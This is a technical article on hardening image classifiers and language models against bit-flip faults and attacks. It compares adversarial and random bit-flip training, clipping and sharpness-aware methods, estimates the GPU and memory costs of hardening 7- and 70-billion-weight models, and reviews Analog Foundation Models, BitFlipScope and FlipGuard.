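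Random training does surprisingly well against chosen bit flips, given that random noise in a classifier's inputs is a weak defence against chosen changes to those inputs. Stutz and colleagues point to the number of flips as an explanation. Their random training flipped 2% of all bits, or about 880,000 per step, including 110,000 top bits, while the adversarial training used 160 flips. A network that has learned to work despite so much random damage also has some protection against a few hundred well-chosen flips.

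### The attack used for testing decides the result

The 80 attacks varied widely in strength. With 320 flips, an attack that searched the whole network and aimed only to raise the loss got stuck, increasing the undefended network's error from 4.89% to just 8.54%. The same attack left the clipped network with an error of 24.04% and the adversarially trained one with 10.01%, so this test alone would have made both defences look harmful. The attack that sent every image to one category raised the undefended network's error to 91.18%.

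Progressive bit search also gave misleading results. With 320 flips, it raised the clipped network's error to only 24.96%, while the new attacks raised it to 60.76%. It needed on average 2,187 flips to ruin the adversarially trained network and 2,253 for the randomly trained one, which would suggest that adversarial training had no advantage over random training.

The number of bit flips needed to ruin the undefended network depended heavily on its normalisation method, a design choice unrelated to security. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network using averages stored during training. An undefended network with batch normalisation took 54 flips to ruin. One with group normalisation, which computes its averages afresh for each image, took 385, more than the 213 needed for a clipped network with batch normalisation. Language models generally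 use normalisation without stored averages, so they can't gain robustness by switching from batch normalisation.

The most damaging attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks targeted the first or last layer. When the attacker could not change either layer, 320 flips raised the clipped network's error only from 5.34% to 5.80%, and the undefended network's from 4.89% to 7.46%. Based on the published layer sizes, these two layers hold about 4,300 main weights, less than 0.1% of the total. Keeping a protected copy of those few kilobytes might therefore work better than adversarial training did, with almost no overhead. This may not hold for every network. In a version with half as many channels, attacks on the remaining layers still raised the error to 54% in the undefended network, but only to about 10% in the clipped one.

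### Where the training helped most, and where it failed

The adversarial search made its clearest difference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits and about the easiest task in the field. After 240 flips, the error of a network with 1.1 million weights was 90.11% with clipping, 81.16% with random training and 41.66% with adversarial training. Aiming the search at a randomly chosen wrong category in each step lowered the error further, to 31.23%. The search reduced error by 40 to 50 percentage points compared with random training, because clipping did little on this network and random training stopped protecting it after about 80 flips.

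TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories of small photographs, was much harder. A ResNet-18 with 11.7 million weights misclassified 36.77% of the images before any attack.

| TinyImageNet | No flips | 80 flips | 160 flips | 240 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.77% | 99.70% | 99.78% | 99.78% |
| Clipping | 37.42% | 54.47% | 82.94% | 96.37% |
| Clipping and random flips | 42.30% | 58.11% | 76.74% | 99.94% |
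| Clipping and adversarial flips | 37.83% | 52.91% | 61.06% | 97.73% |

At 160 flips, the adversarial method beats random training by almost 16 points and also has higher clean accuracy. At 240 flips, every network is close to guessing. So the search can help more on a harder task than it did on CIFAR-10, but only within a narrow range of attack sizes.

Training against more flips made the network less robust. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against 320 flips had an error of 42.79% when the attacker made 320 flips, compared with 26.22% for a network trained against 160. Training against 480 flips raised the error to 44.66%. Clean error also rose slightly, to 5.99%. Stutz and colleagues suspect that the task becomes too hard to learn, and that the network would need more capacity or a better training schedule. They didn't test either idea.

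The method is also very sensitive to the details of the search, most clearly in the MNIST results. One such detail is momentum, which carries part of each gradient step over into the next. All the errors below are for an attack of 240 flips.

| Flips allowed in training | Search without momentum | Search with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 31.71% | 84.83% |
| 240 | 85.12% | 41.27% |
| 320 | 85.57% | 39.92% |

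The defence worked only without momentum in the first row and only with it in the other two. A developer can't predict from these numbers which setting will work for a new network, and would have to train several and attack each of them thoroughly. This is only tedious with a small classifier, but any estimate of the defence's cost should include the repeated runs. Aiming the flips at a random category made MNIST training much steadier, with errors of 30% to 31% at all three sizes. On CIFAR-10 it raised the clean error to 7.46% and gave no consistent benefit. Searching for the worst flips for every category in each step would be more thorough, but with ten categories it would take a hundred search passes, which Stutz and colleagues considered too computationally demanding.

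### Training on one fixed set of faults

At a given voltage, mostly the same memory cells on a chip fail each time, so earlier researchers measured the faults of a particular chip and trained the network on exactly those. Stutz and colleagues tested this method as a comparison, and their result is a reason for caution about any defence that trains on a narrow set of corruptions.

Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern of faults, with 2.5% of the bits flipped, and its error under that pattern was 7.87%. When they removed some of the faults, leaving 1% of the bits flipped, the error rose to 14.14%, even though the network had seen all the remaining faults in training. The effect was much larger with faults measured on a real chip. A network trained at a fault rate of 0.63% had an error of 10.76% at that rate, but 85.84% when only 0.1% of the bits were faulty. Raising the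 chip's voltage would therefore have made this network useless, because a higher voltage reduces the number of faults.

The likely explanation is that the network learns to rely on faults that never change instead of learning to tolerate them. If a certain bit always flips, training can settle on a stored value that becomes right only after the flip, so the weight is wrong when the fault disappears. Clipping reduced the problem, but a clipped network trained on one pattern of bit flips still had an error of 61.59% when 2.5% of its bits flipped at random.

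Training on random flips avoids this because the flips are different in every step. Two networks trained this way, with separate clipping limits for each layer, kept their error below 12% on faults measured on three real chips, and the one trained with more flips stayed below 9%. Neither was trained on those faults, and on one chip the faults ran along whole columns of memory instead of being scattered.

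The same objection applies to Rowhammer, because the weak cells differ from one memory module to the next, so training against the map of one module would probably not help on another. Adversarial training has less of this problem because it searches again on the current weights at every step, but it is still tied to one type of search. The networks in the study were trained against an attack on the whole network, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier was weakest against attacks that concentrated on its last layer.

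### Sharpness-aware training

A cheaper relative of adversarial training already exists for a different purpose. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights where the loss stays low in the whole neighbourhood, since such "flat" solutions tend to do better on new data. *Sharpness-aware Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives its objective as

min over *w* of max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ ρ of L(*w* + *δ*)

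This method has the same min-max form but limits the imagined attacker differently. The change *δ* can touch every weight, but its overall length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) may not exceed ρ. This limit makes the inner problem easy, so the method takes a single step of length ρ along the gradient, then updates the clean weights with the gradient computed at the shifted weights. *FlatNAS* (2024) notes that this takes two passes per update, the same as random bit error training.

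The method trains the network against a slight change to all its weights, whereas an attacker who flips bits makes large changes to a few. In the CIFAR-10 network with weights clipped at 0.05, one top-bit flip changes a weight by about 0.05, which reaches the whole limit at the common setting of ρ = 0.05. A set of 320 such flips has a length of 0.05 × √320, or about 0.9, which is eighteen times the limit. The change used in training is spread over 5.5 million weights, at roughly 0.00002 each.

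The published results are divided in a way that fits this. *FlatENN* (2023) studied quantised networks in which most intermediate values are zero, which saves computation. With faulty weights, these networks were up to 11.13% less accurate than standard ones. The paper attributes much of the loss to sharper minima and proposes sharpness-aware training to reduce it. *SAMSON* (2022) scales the permitted change to the range of weights in each layer, and reports that its measure of sharpness correlates strongly with robustness. However, *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* finds that sharpness-aware minimisation does not make networks more resilient to corrupted weights. *FAT-RABBIT* adds a version modified specifically for large bit-wise changes, which suggests that its designers saw the same mismatch.

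Hessian-aware training targets flatness more directly by using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. An earlier version of that paper, *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025), reports that attackers needed two to three times as many bit flips to do the same harm, with no loss of clean accuracy. The number of weights in which a single flip caused a serious drop in accuracy fell by 20% to 25%. This is a modest gain, since at least three-quarters of those weak points remained and an attacker needs only a few.

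### What carries over to transformers

All the networks that Stutz and colleagues attacked were convolutional image classifiers. *What Makes Vision Transformers Robust Towards Bit-Flip Attack?* provides the closest evidence for transformers. In that study, the flips that an attack chose were concentrated in the classification layer and in the feed-forward layers of the first and last few blocks. The first and last layers of the 2021 networks were also weak, so protecting the first and last layers may help transformers too. In a large language model, this would mean protecting far more weights. The output layer of LLaMA-3-8B has about 525 million, roughly 6.5% of the model, compared with 2,560 in the output layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier.

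We have less reason to expect the adversarial training itself to carry over to very large models. The largest network that Stutz and colleagues trained this way had 11.7 million weights, and LLaMA-3-8B has nearly 700 times as many. The training could handle no more flips in their largest network than in their smallest. The variant that did best on MNIST aimed at one wrong category per step, which covers all ten categories in a few dozen steps. A language model chooses among some 128,000 word fragments, so if training ran for 98,000 steps, as it did on CIFAR-10, most fragments would be targeted once or never.

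## What such training would cost at 7 and 70 billion parameters

Several researchers reject training defences for language models because of the computation they require. *BitFlipScope* offers its repair method as a way to avoid "costly fine-tuning or full retraining", and Liu and Chen object that robust training needs extra optimisation at the scale of a language model. Engineers of analog chips, which compute with slightly inaccurate weights, object more strongly. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) warns of "prohibitive computational costs" and of training runs that do not fit into GPU memory. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) calls retraining a serious barrier to using such chips.

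All four works propose an alternative that needs less computing, so they have a reason to stress how much training needs. Whether they are right depends mostly on the kind of training. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on a billion tokens (words or word fragments) takes about 29 GPU-hours (hours of work by one GPU). Pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours for a model with 70 billion weights.

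### Operations and GPU-hours

These figures come from a common rule of thumb:

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the forward computation takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. The backward computation takes about four more, two to carry the error back to the previous layer and two to calculate the weight's gradient. This count leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is small unless the texts are very long.

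We assume that one GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the nominal peak of an NVIDIA H100 in bfloat16. Fine-tuning 7 billion weights on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is 105,000 seconds, or 29 hours, on one GPU.

Training on random flips takes two passes per training step. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlipGuard, a language-model defence that also needs about two, because it compares clean and damaged outputs at every step. Adversarial training with a ten-step search takes 11 or 12 passes per training step.

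| GPU-hours | Ordinary training | Random flips | Ten-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 7 billion weights on 1 billion tokens | 29 | 58 | 320–350 |
| Fine-tuning 70 billion weights on 1 billion tokens | 290 | 580 | 3,200–3,500 |
| Pretraining 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens | 58,000 | 117,000 | 640,000–700,000 |
| Pretraining 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | 8.8 million | 48–53 million |

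At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, adversarial fine-tuning on a billion tokens would cost about $1,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and $10,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one, which a university group could afford. Adversarial pretraining of the larger model could fairly be called prohibitive. It would cost around $150 million, compared with $13 million for ordinary pretraining, and on 10,000 GPUs it would take about 200 to 220 days instead of 18.

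A developer could reduce the computation by running the search on less text than the update. If each of the ten search passes used a tenth of the batch, the step would take 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 2 times the computation of an ordinary one, the same as random training. The flips it found would probably do less damage on other text, so the model might learn less from them. Choosing the largest changes among 7 billion weights adds little time. A GPU can read that many numbers from its memory in a few hundredths of a second at most, while a training pass on a batch of a million tokens takes one GPU 105 seconds.

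The table covers only one successful run. Adversarial training is so sensitive to its settings that a developer might have to train six versions, as Stutz and colleagues did on MNIST, and attack each one. Suppose the tests matched theirs on CIFAR-10, with 80 attacks of 100 rounds, and each round used 100 texts of 2,000 tokens. For a model of 7 billion weights, a round would take 21 seconds on one GPU, and the 8,000 rounds would take 47 GPU-hours, more than ordinary fine-tuning. Training and testing six versions would take 2,200 to 2,400 GPU-hours and cost roughly $7,000. Both figures would be ten times higher for 70 billion weights. A company that sells access to a model could still afford this.

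The weakest assumption is the figure of a billion tokens. We can't calculate from the formula how much text a model needs before it tolerates damaged weights, and can only find out by experiment.

### A published run: Analog Foundation Models

The closest large experiment is *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), in which a group led by IBM retrained two language models to work on analog chips. Such a chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. It applies the inputs as voltages, and the currents through the cells add up to the result, so the weights don't have to move to a separate processor. This could save a great deal of energy, but the chip can't set conductances exactly, so every weight ends up slightly wrong, by a different amount on each chip.

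The group used Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, and Llama-3.2-1B, with 1.2 billion. They had no access to the original training data, so they let each model write its own, 20 billion tokens in all. A training step then went like this:

1. The program adds random noise to every weight. The noise follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is 2% of the largest weight in the same output channel (3% for the smaller model).
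2. It runs a batch of text through the noisy model, rounding the inputs and outputs of each layer to 8 bits as the chip would.
3. It compares the result with the prediction of the original, undamaged model and computes the gradient of the difference. This use of another model's predictions as the target is called distillation.
4. It updates the clean weights and clips any that lie more than a few standard deviations from zero.

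In a smaller trial on a billion tokens of web text, training Phi-3-mini without distillation lowered average accuracy from 67.0% to 58.9%. A model that trains on new text in the ordinary way starts to imitate that text and loses some of what it learned before. Fine-tuning a finished model to harden it carries the same risk, whatever kind of damage the training simulates.

#### Comparing the bill with the formula

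Training Phi-3-mini took about 230 hours on 96 NVIDIA V100 GPUs, or 22,000 GPU-hours. The formula gives 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 318 GPU-hours at the assumed speed, too low by a factor of about 70.

Most of the difference comes from old hardware. Büchel and colleagues report that 8 of the newer A100 GPUs finish in the same time as 48 V100s, so the run was equivalent to about 3,700 A100-hours. An H100 has about three times the nominal speed of an A100. Distillation also adds a forward pass through the original model, which raises the operations per weight per token from six to eight. Correcting for GPU speed and distillation raises the estimate to about 1,350 A100-hours, which is still too low by a factor of 2.7.

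The simulated noise and rounding made the main calculations about three times slower, which is enough to explain the rest. The training settings also list two epochs, or passes over the data. If each covered all 20 billion tokens, only a factor of 1.4 is left to explain.

The rule gives a reasonable count of operations, but the assumed speed is optimistic for code that damages weights during training. The unoptimised bit-flipping code of Stutz and colleagues caused a similar overrun. A cautious developer might multiply the table's figures by two or three.

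Llama-3.2-1B took about 90 hours on the same 96 GPUs. Both runs were short compared with the models' original training. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) lists 3.3 trillion training tokens for Phi-3-mini and 9 trillion for Llama-3.2-1B, so the 20 billion tokens in each run were 0.6% and 0.2% of those totals. Even so, Büchel and colleagues concede that many researchers would lack the resources to repeat the work.

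#### What the retraining bought

The group tested the models with noise measured on a real 64-core chip, drawing the noise ten times for each test.

| Average accuracy on nine tests | No noise | Chip noise |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Phi-3-mini, retrained | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, retrained | 43.2% | 40.9% |

Retraining recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise and lowered accuracy without noise by around two points. The comparison slightly disadvantages the retrained models, because they also used 8-bit inputs and outputs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original Phi-3-mini averaged 58.5% under noise, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points between draws. The retrained version averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0, so its accuracy on any one chip would also be much more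 predictable.

The noise also reduced the share of harmful requests that the original Phi-3-mini refused, from 82.0% to 73.3%. In the retrained version, the share fell only from 81.5% to 80.7%. Llama-3.2-1B had no such drop, but after retraining it refused 16.4% of harmless requests, up from 8.0%.

Phi-3-mini, the larger model, got less than half of the benefit from a billion tokens. Under chip noise it averaged 63.7% after 1 billion tokens, 66.0% after 10 billion and 66.3% after 20 billion. Extending Llama-3.2-1B's training to 40 billion tokens lowered its average slightly. If hardening against bit flips also needed 20 billion tokens, adversarial fine-tuning would take 6,400 to 7,000 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion weights and 64,000 to 70,000 for one with 70 billion. At $3 an hour, that is about $20,000 and $200,000, a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

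Clipping produced most of the improvement, as it had for Stutz and colleagues on image classifiers. In a trial with Phi-3-mini, training with clipping raised average accuracy under noise by 2.5 points, and adding noise during training raised it by another 0.5. Clipping needs no extra passes, so it is the obvious thing to try first on a large model, before any kind of search.

Büchel and colleagues also found some reason to start hardening before fine-tuning. They repeated part of RoBERTa's pretraining with simulated hardware errors, using about 20% of the original tokens. This took 35 hours on eight V100s for RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. After fine-tuning, the model averaged 85.2% across language tasks under noise, compared with 83.3% when only fine-tuning included the errors and 86.0% for the original model without noise. The gain came mainly from tasks with little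 training data. Two points would hardly justify repeating a fifth of the pretraining of a 70-billion-weight model, which would take about 900,000 GPU-hours for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, even without a search.

#### Why the result does not cover an attack

The noise in these experiments is random and changes every weight slightly, so the errors mostly cancel when a layer adds up thousands of products. An attacker who flips the top bit of an INT8 weight changes it by slightly more than the largest weight in its channel, which is 50 times the standard deviation of the training noise for Phi-3-mini. A random error that large would essentially never occur in training. The attacker also picks the weights where such an error does the most harm. *Analog Foundation Models* is good evidence that developers can afford to retrain a language model with billions of weights against small random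 errors, and that the retraining works. It does not measure how many bit flips an attacker would need to damage the retrained model.

Even for analog chips, there is now a cheaper alternative to retraining. Karfakis and Gupta use fixed rotations to mix each layer's inputs and outputs, which stops a few very large values from dominating without changing the network's function. In a simulation with one type of memory cell, the method raised the accuracy of the language model Phi-4 from 27.0% to 72.2% without training any weights, compared with 74.4% when there were no analog errors. They report that their results match or come close to those of published retraining methods. Developers who can get the same protection this way have no reason to retrain, even if they can afford to.

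### Memory and stored copies

Training needs far more memory than running a model. The usual optimiser, Adam, adjusts each update using running averages of past gradients, and a typical setup takes about 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 bytes for the working weight in bfloat16
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that tiny updates don't vanish in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square

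Hardening adds a damaged copy of the weights, at 2 bytes each if the program keeps it in bfloat16.

| Memory, without intermediate results | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model in INT8 | 7 GB | 70 GB |
| Ordinary training with Adam | 112 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Training with a damaged copy | 126 GB | 1,260 GB |

A GPU with 80 GB can run the larger model in INT8, with little memory to spare. Hardening that model would take at least 16 such GPUs, and more in practice, because training also has to store each layer's intermediate results for the backward computation. For many operators, this memory requirement is a bigger obstacle than the GPU-hours. Someone who runs a 7-billion-weight model on one small graphics card cannot fine-tune all of its weights on that card, even slowly.

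The damaged copy adds only an eighth to the memory, and a program can avoid even that by damaging the working weights in place. If it records which bits it flipped, it can flip them again to undo the damage. It could also rebuild the clean working weights from the more precise copy after each search. The number of search steps doesn't affect memory use, because each step can reuse the same space for its gradients.

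Too little memory also slows training. To fit their training onto V100s, Büchel and colleagues divided the gradients and running averages among the GPUs, moved some data to the host computers' memory and recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. An A100 is nominally about 2.5 times as fast as a V100, but it did as much work as six V100s. They attribute the gain to more efficient training on GPUs with more memory.

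Long training runs save checkpoints, copies of the training state from which the run can resume after a crash. A checkpoint must hold the precise weights and both running averages, at 12 bytes per weight, but not the gradients. That comes to 84 GB for 7 billion weights and 840 GB for 70 billion. Twenty checkpoints would take up 1.7 TB or 17 TB. At an assumed $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $34 or $340 a month, which is trivial next to the cost of the computation. Hardening doesn't make the checkpoints larger, because the program discards the damaged weights at every step. The finished model also stays the same size, at 14 GB or 140 GB in bfloat16 and half that in INT8.

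### What LoRA saves and what it leaves alone

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual way to fine-tune a large model on modest hardware. It leaves each weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices *A* and *B* beside it. In the notation of Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, the layer then computes

*y* = *Wx* + (α/*r*) *BAx*

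where *x* is the input, *r* the rank (the width of the thin matrices) and α a constant. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, *A* and *B* together hold about 65,500, or 0.4% as many.

Only these added weights need gradients, precise copies and running averages, which take around 0.1 GB for a 7-billion-weight model with such matrices in the attention layers. The fixed weights take another 14 GB in bfloat16, bringing the total to about 14 GB, compared with 112 GB for ordinary training. For 70 billion weights, the total is about 141 GB instead of 1,120 GB. Checkpoints shrink even more, because they only need to hold the added matrices.

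The saving in computation is much smaller. The program no longer computes gradients for the fixed weights, which removes two of the six operations per weight per token. The other four remain because the error must still pass back through every layer to reach the added matrices. Fine-tuning 7 billion weights on a billion tokens falls from 29 GPU-hours to about 19, and random-flip training falls from 58 to about 39.

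Keeping the weights fixed saves almost no computation in adversarial training, because the search for damaging flips in those weights still needs their gradients. A step takes 10 × 6 + 4 = 64 operations per weight and token, compared with 66 for full adversarial training with 11 passes. The memory also rises to about 42 GB for 7 billion weights, with 14 GB each for the clean weights, the damaged weights and the search gradients, but this is still only a third of what full adversarial training needs.

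LoRA's drawback as a defence is that it doesn't change the weights an attacker will flip. Their values and scales stay the same, so each flip changes a weight by as much as before. The developer also can't clip these weights, although clipping is the most effective part of the training and takes the least compute. Training the added matrices can make the rest of the model less sensitive to errors, but the matrices can't correct a particular flip that didn't occur during training.

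After training, the developer can add (α/*r*)*BA* to *W* and store a single matrix again. This usually changes each weight only slightly, so large weights stay large. Keeping the matrices separate requires some extra computation for every answer and gives the attacker more numbers to corrupt, often stored in a 16-bit format with exponent bits.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA in a simulation where part of the model ran on analog circuits. On a measure of how well its answers overlapped with the correct ones, the model scored 48.5% with exact inputs to those circuits and 31.5% with noisy inputs, even though the same noise was present in training. Rescaling the inputs and letting the eight largest input channels bypass the noise raised the score to 43.9%. In this experiment, then, LoRA's small additions were not enough alone, and the model also needed a change in how it represented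 its numbers. The noise was in the inputs and not in the stored weights, so the experiment is only a rough guide to bit flips.

### Doing it again after every change

Developers usually modify a model after release by fine-tuning it on new data, adapting it to customers' tasks or compressing it for other hardware, and each of these changes can weaken the hardening. A few thousand ordinary training steps without clipping or simulated damage do nothing to keep the weights in a robust arrangement. Li and colleagues make a similar point about analog chips, where full retraining for every new task multiplies the cost.

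If a developer updated the model every month and repeated adversarial fine-tuning on a billion tokens each time, the training would take about 4,000 GPU-hours a year for 7 billion weights and 40,000 for 70 billion, or about $12,000 and $120,000. With 20 billion tokens per update, the annual cost for 70 billion weights would rise to $2.4 million. Five specialised versions of the model would cost five times as much, unless the developer could harden the shared model once and keep most of the benefit. Estimates of a single run leave out these repeated costs, which could be far higher than the cost of the first run.

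Requantisation, which means storing the weights in a different number format, changes the errors that bit flips cause. A flip affects a 4-bit weight differently from an 8-bit one, and a new rule for choosing the scales changes the size of every error. A model trained against INT8 flips would have been trained on errors that no longer occur.

Ordinary accuracy may fall only slightly after requantising. When Büchel and colleagues rounded their retrained Phi-3-mini to 4-bit weights without further training, its average score fell from 68.4% to 66.6%. Robustness to bit flips chosen by an attacker may fall more, since the 4-bit ResNet-20 of 2020 was easier to attack than the 8-bit one. A developer should at least run the attacks again after requantising, which would take about 47 GPU-hours for 7 billion weights by the earlier estimate.

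### Three kinds of delay

Adversarial training before deployment delays a model's release, but it doesn't slow the model's answers or the service's recovery after an attack. Adversarial fine-tuning of 7 billion weights on a billion tokens would take 40 to 44 hours on eight GPUs. For 70 billion weights, it would take 50 to 55 hours on 64 GPUs. Two days is a short delay in a release schedule, though a developer who had to ship an urgent correction might skip this training for that version.

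Such training adds no time to each answer as long as it leaves the architecture and the number format unchanged, because the hardened model has the same number of weights and does the same multiplications with different values. Some methods in the family do add time. RA-BNN widened its layers, and LoRA matrices that stay separate need their own multiplications. Training-free defences such as the rotations of Liu and Chen also add some work to every answer.

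For a busy service, adversarial fine-tuning can take less compute overall than a defence that adds work to every answer. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes 66 to 72 billion operations per weight, the same as producing 33 to 36 billion tokens. If the other defence adds 5% to the work of every answer, its added compute would exceed that of the fine-tuning after roughly 700 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. A widely used service can produce that many, but a small company's private model may never do so. The comparison assumes that both defences work equally well and that nobody has to repeat the training.

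Recovery time matters only once the weights in memory are wrong. Even then, a hardened model that still works well enough may not need immediate recovery, which helps in a device that cannot stop. If it doesn't work well enough, the operator has to notice the damage and then either restore the old weights or train the damaged ones.

### Reloading a clean copy or fine-tuning the damaged one

Reloading is usually much faster. At an assumed 2 GB per second from a local disk, an INT8 model of 7 billion weights loads in 3.5 seconds and one of 70 billion in 35 seconds. Restarting the software may add a minute or more. The operator can then use a checksum to confirm that every bit is correct.

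Repair by fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take 29 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 290 for the 70-billion-parameter model. A repair might need much less text, and 10 million tokens would take about 18 minutes on one GPU for the smaller model and 3 GPU-hours for the larger. But the machine that serves the model often lacks the memory for training, so the operator would have to copy the damaged weights to another machine and then copy the repaired weights back. Copying clean weights to the serving machine would be less work. The repaired model could also have new errors, so the operator would have to test it before relying on it.

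*BitFlipScope* makes the best case that reloading can be difficult. Storage and network speed limit how fast an operator can move a large model. Saved copies may be fragmented or corrupt, and some devices keep no clean copy at all. The method therefore finds the damaged part first. If a clean model is available, it runs the same inputs through both models, finds the layer where their intermediate results start to differ, and compares only the weights there. For a representative model, this reduced the comparisons from 1.88 billion to 16.8 million. Replacing the damaged matrix restored full accuracy in every case tested.

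Making fewer comparisons saves little time, because a GPU can make 1.88 billion of them in well under a second. Moving the data takes longer. In a data centre, copying the whole INT8 file takes only seconds, so finding the damaged layer first gains little. On a remote device with a connection of 100 megabits per second, the 7 GB file would take over nine minutes to transfer, while a single matrix of 45 million weights would take less than four seconds. Replacing only that matrix is clearly better there, provided that the rest of the model is intact.

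Without a clean copy, the method has to work from the damaged model alone. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its result to a running total. The program makes each block's contribution slightly larger and then slightly smaller, and measures how the loss changes. If the loss rises sharply when the contribution grows and falls when it shrinks, the program treats the block as damaged and switches it off.

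In tests with one flipped bit, this method raised the MMLU accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the damage. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 3.9% to 56%, compared with 69%. Locating the fault required at most a few hundred forward passes on small batches, and no gradients. Fine-tuning might recover some of the remaining 10 to 13 points, but a device without room for a spare copy of the weights is unlikely to have room to train them.

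## Fine-tuning language models with random bit flips: FlipGuard, 2025

FlipGuard hardens language models by fine-tuning them on random bit flips and keeping one particular bit of every weight at zero. Chen and colleagues presented it in November 2025 and tested it on models of up to 3 billion weights, about 250 times the size of the largest image classifier that Stutz and colleagues trained on adversarial flips. The training resembles the random bit error training in that earlier study. It recovers part of the lost accuracy, but some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's account of which bits matter.

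### How a training step works

The developer starts from a finished model and a dataset for the task it should do. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a share of the weights at random, say 1%, and flips one randomly chosen bit in each. This gives a damaged copy θ̃ of the clean weights θ.
2. It runs the same text through both versions and measures how far apart their outputs are.
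3. It adds this difference to the ordinary loss for the task and updates the clean weights.
4. It clips every weight to a range just inside −2 to 2.

The quantity that training minimises is

L = L_task(θ) + λ L_SC(θ̃, θ)

where L_SC, the self-correction loss, is the average over the training texts *x* of ‖f_θ̃(*x*) − f_θ(*x*)‖. Here f stands for the model's outputs, the bars for the length of the difference between them, and λ for the weight of this term. Suppose the clean model gives two categories the scores 2.0 and −1.0, and the damaged model gives them 1.4 and −0.2. The differences are 0.6 and −0.8, so the length is 1.0. With λ at 0.1, the damage adds 0.1 to the loss. Raising λ makes the model more resilient up to a point, after which it fits the errors at the expense of the task.

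Unlike the formula, the paper's pseudocode computes the task loss on the damaged weights. It also draws the flips once per epoch, or pass through the training data. If the program follows this literally, a five-epoch run would expose the model to only five patterns of damage, and classifiers that Stutz and colleagues trained on one fixed pattern performed badly with any other. The actual program may well draw new flips for every batch.

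### Clearing the top exponent bit

The clipping range comes from the way computers store floating-point numbers. Any weight with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit, and flipping that bit to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸ in 32-bit floating point or bfloat16. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Chen and colleagues found that only 1,445 of the 124,439,808 weights were larger than 2, so clipping changes almost none of them.

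Clipping ensures that the correct value of the top exponent bit is 0 in every weight, so the program can undo a flip in that bit by setting it to 0 before using the weight. If a weight of 0.5 has become 2¹²⁷, clearing the bit turns it back into exactly 0.5. The program has to clear the bit after the flip and before the multiplication, so clearing it once when the model loads is not enough.

This limit is much looser than the clipping that worked well on image classifiers, so it doesn't force the network to spread its computation over more weights. The rule also doesn't depend on fine-tuning. A developer could clip 1,445 weights in a finished GPT-2 and clear the bit at run time, after checking that the model still works.

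Once the top exponent bit is protected, no other single flip can push a weight beyond 2, but a flip can still cause a sizeable error. A weight of 0.05 has the exponent bits 01111010, and flipping the 0 that counts for 4 multiplies the weight by 2⁴, to 0.8. The rule also doesn't stop sign flips, which Galil and colleagues used in their attack. It can't be applied to activations, because clearing the top exponent bit would corrupt the many values that are legitimately larger than 2.

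The idea of guarding exponent bits predates FlipGuard. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) reports that an image classifier's performance dropped very sharply when bits flipped from 0 to 1 but changed little when they flipped from 1 to 0, and it uses this difference to choose which bits to protect. In *UniCASE*, Hassan and Rehman (2026) designed a 16-bit number format that gives the most critical bits stronger error correction. Accuracy stayed within 1% of the 32-bit baseline.

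### What Chen and colleagues measured

The tests covered BERT (an older model mainly for classifying text), GPT-2, Llama 3.2-1B, Gemma 2-2B and OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's first Llama. Training ran for five epochs on two NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards with 11 GB of memory each. Fine-tuning all the weights of a 3-billion-weight model with Adam would take about 48 GB, so training the larger models must have involved LoRA or another memory-saving method. The GPT-2 model is listed as GPT-2 Medium, but its stated count of 124 million weights matches the smallest GPT-2.

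The table shows some of the results when 1% of the model's numbers have a flipped bit. In SST-2, the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and in ARC-Easy it answers school science questions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model and test | Clean | 1% flips, no defence | 1% flips, FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 93.18% | 76.12% | 85.39% |
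| GPT-2, SST-2 | 92.73% | 75.61% | 80.58% |
| Gemma 2-2B, ARC-Easy | 63.87% | 47.26% | 55.63% |
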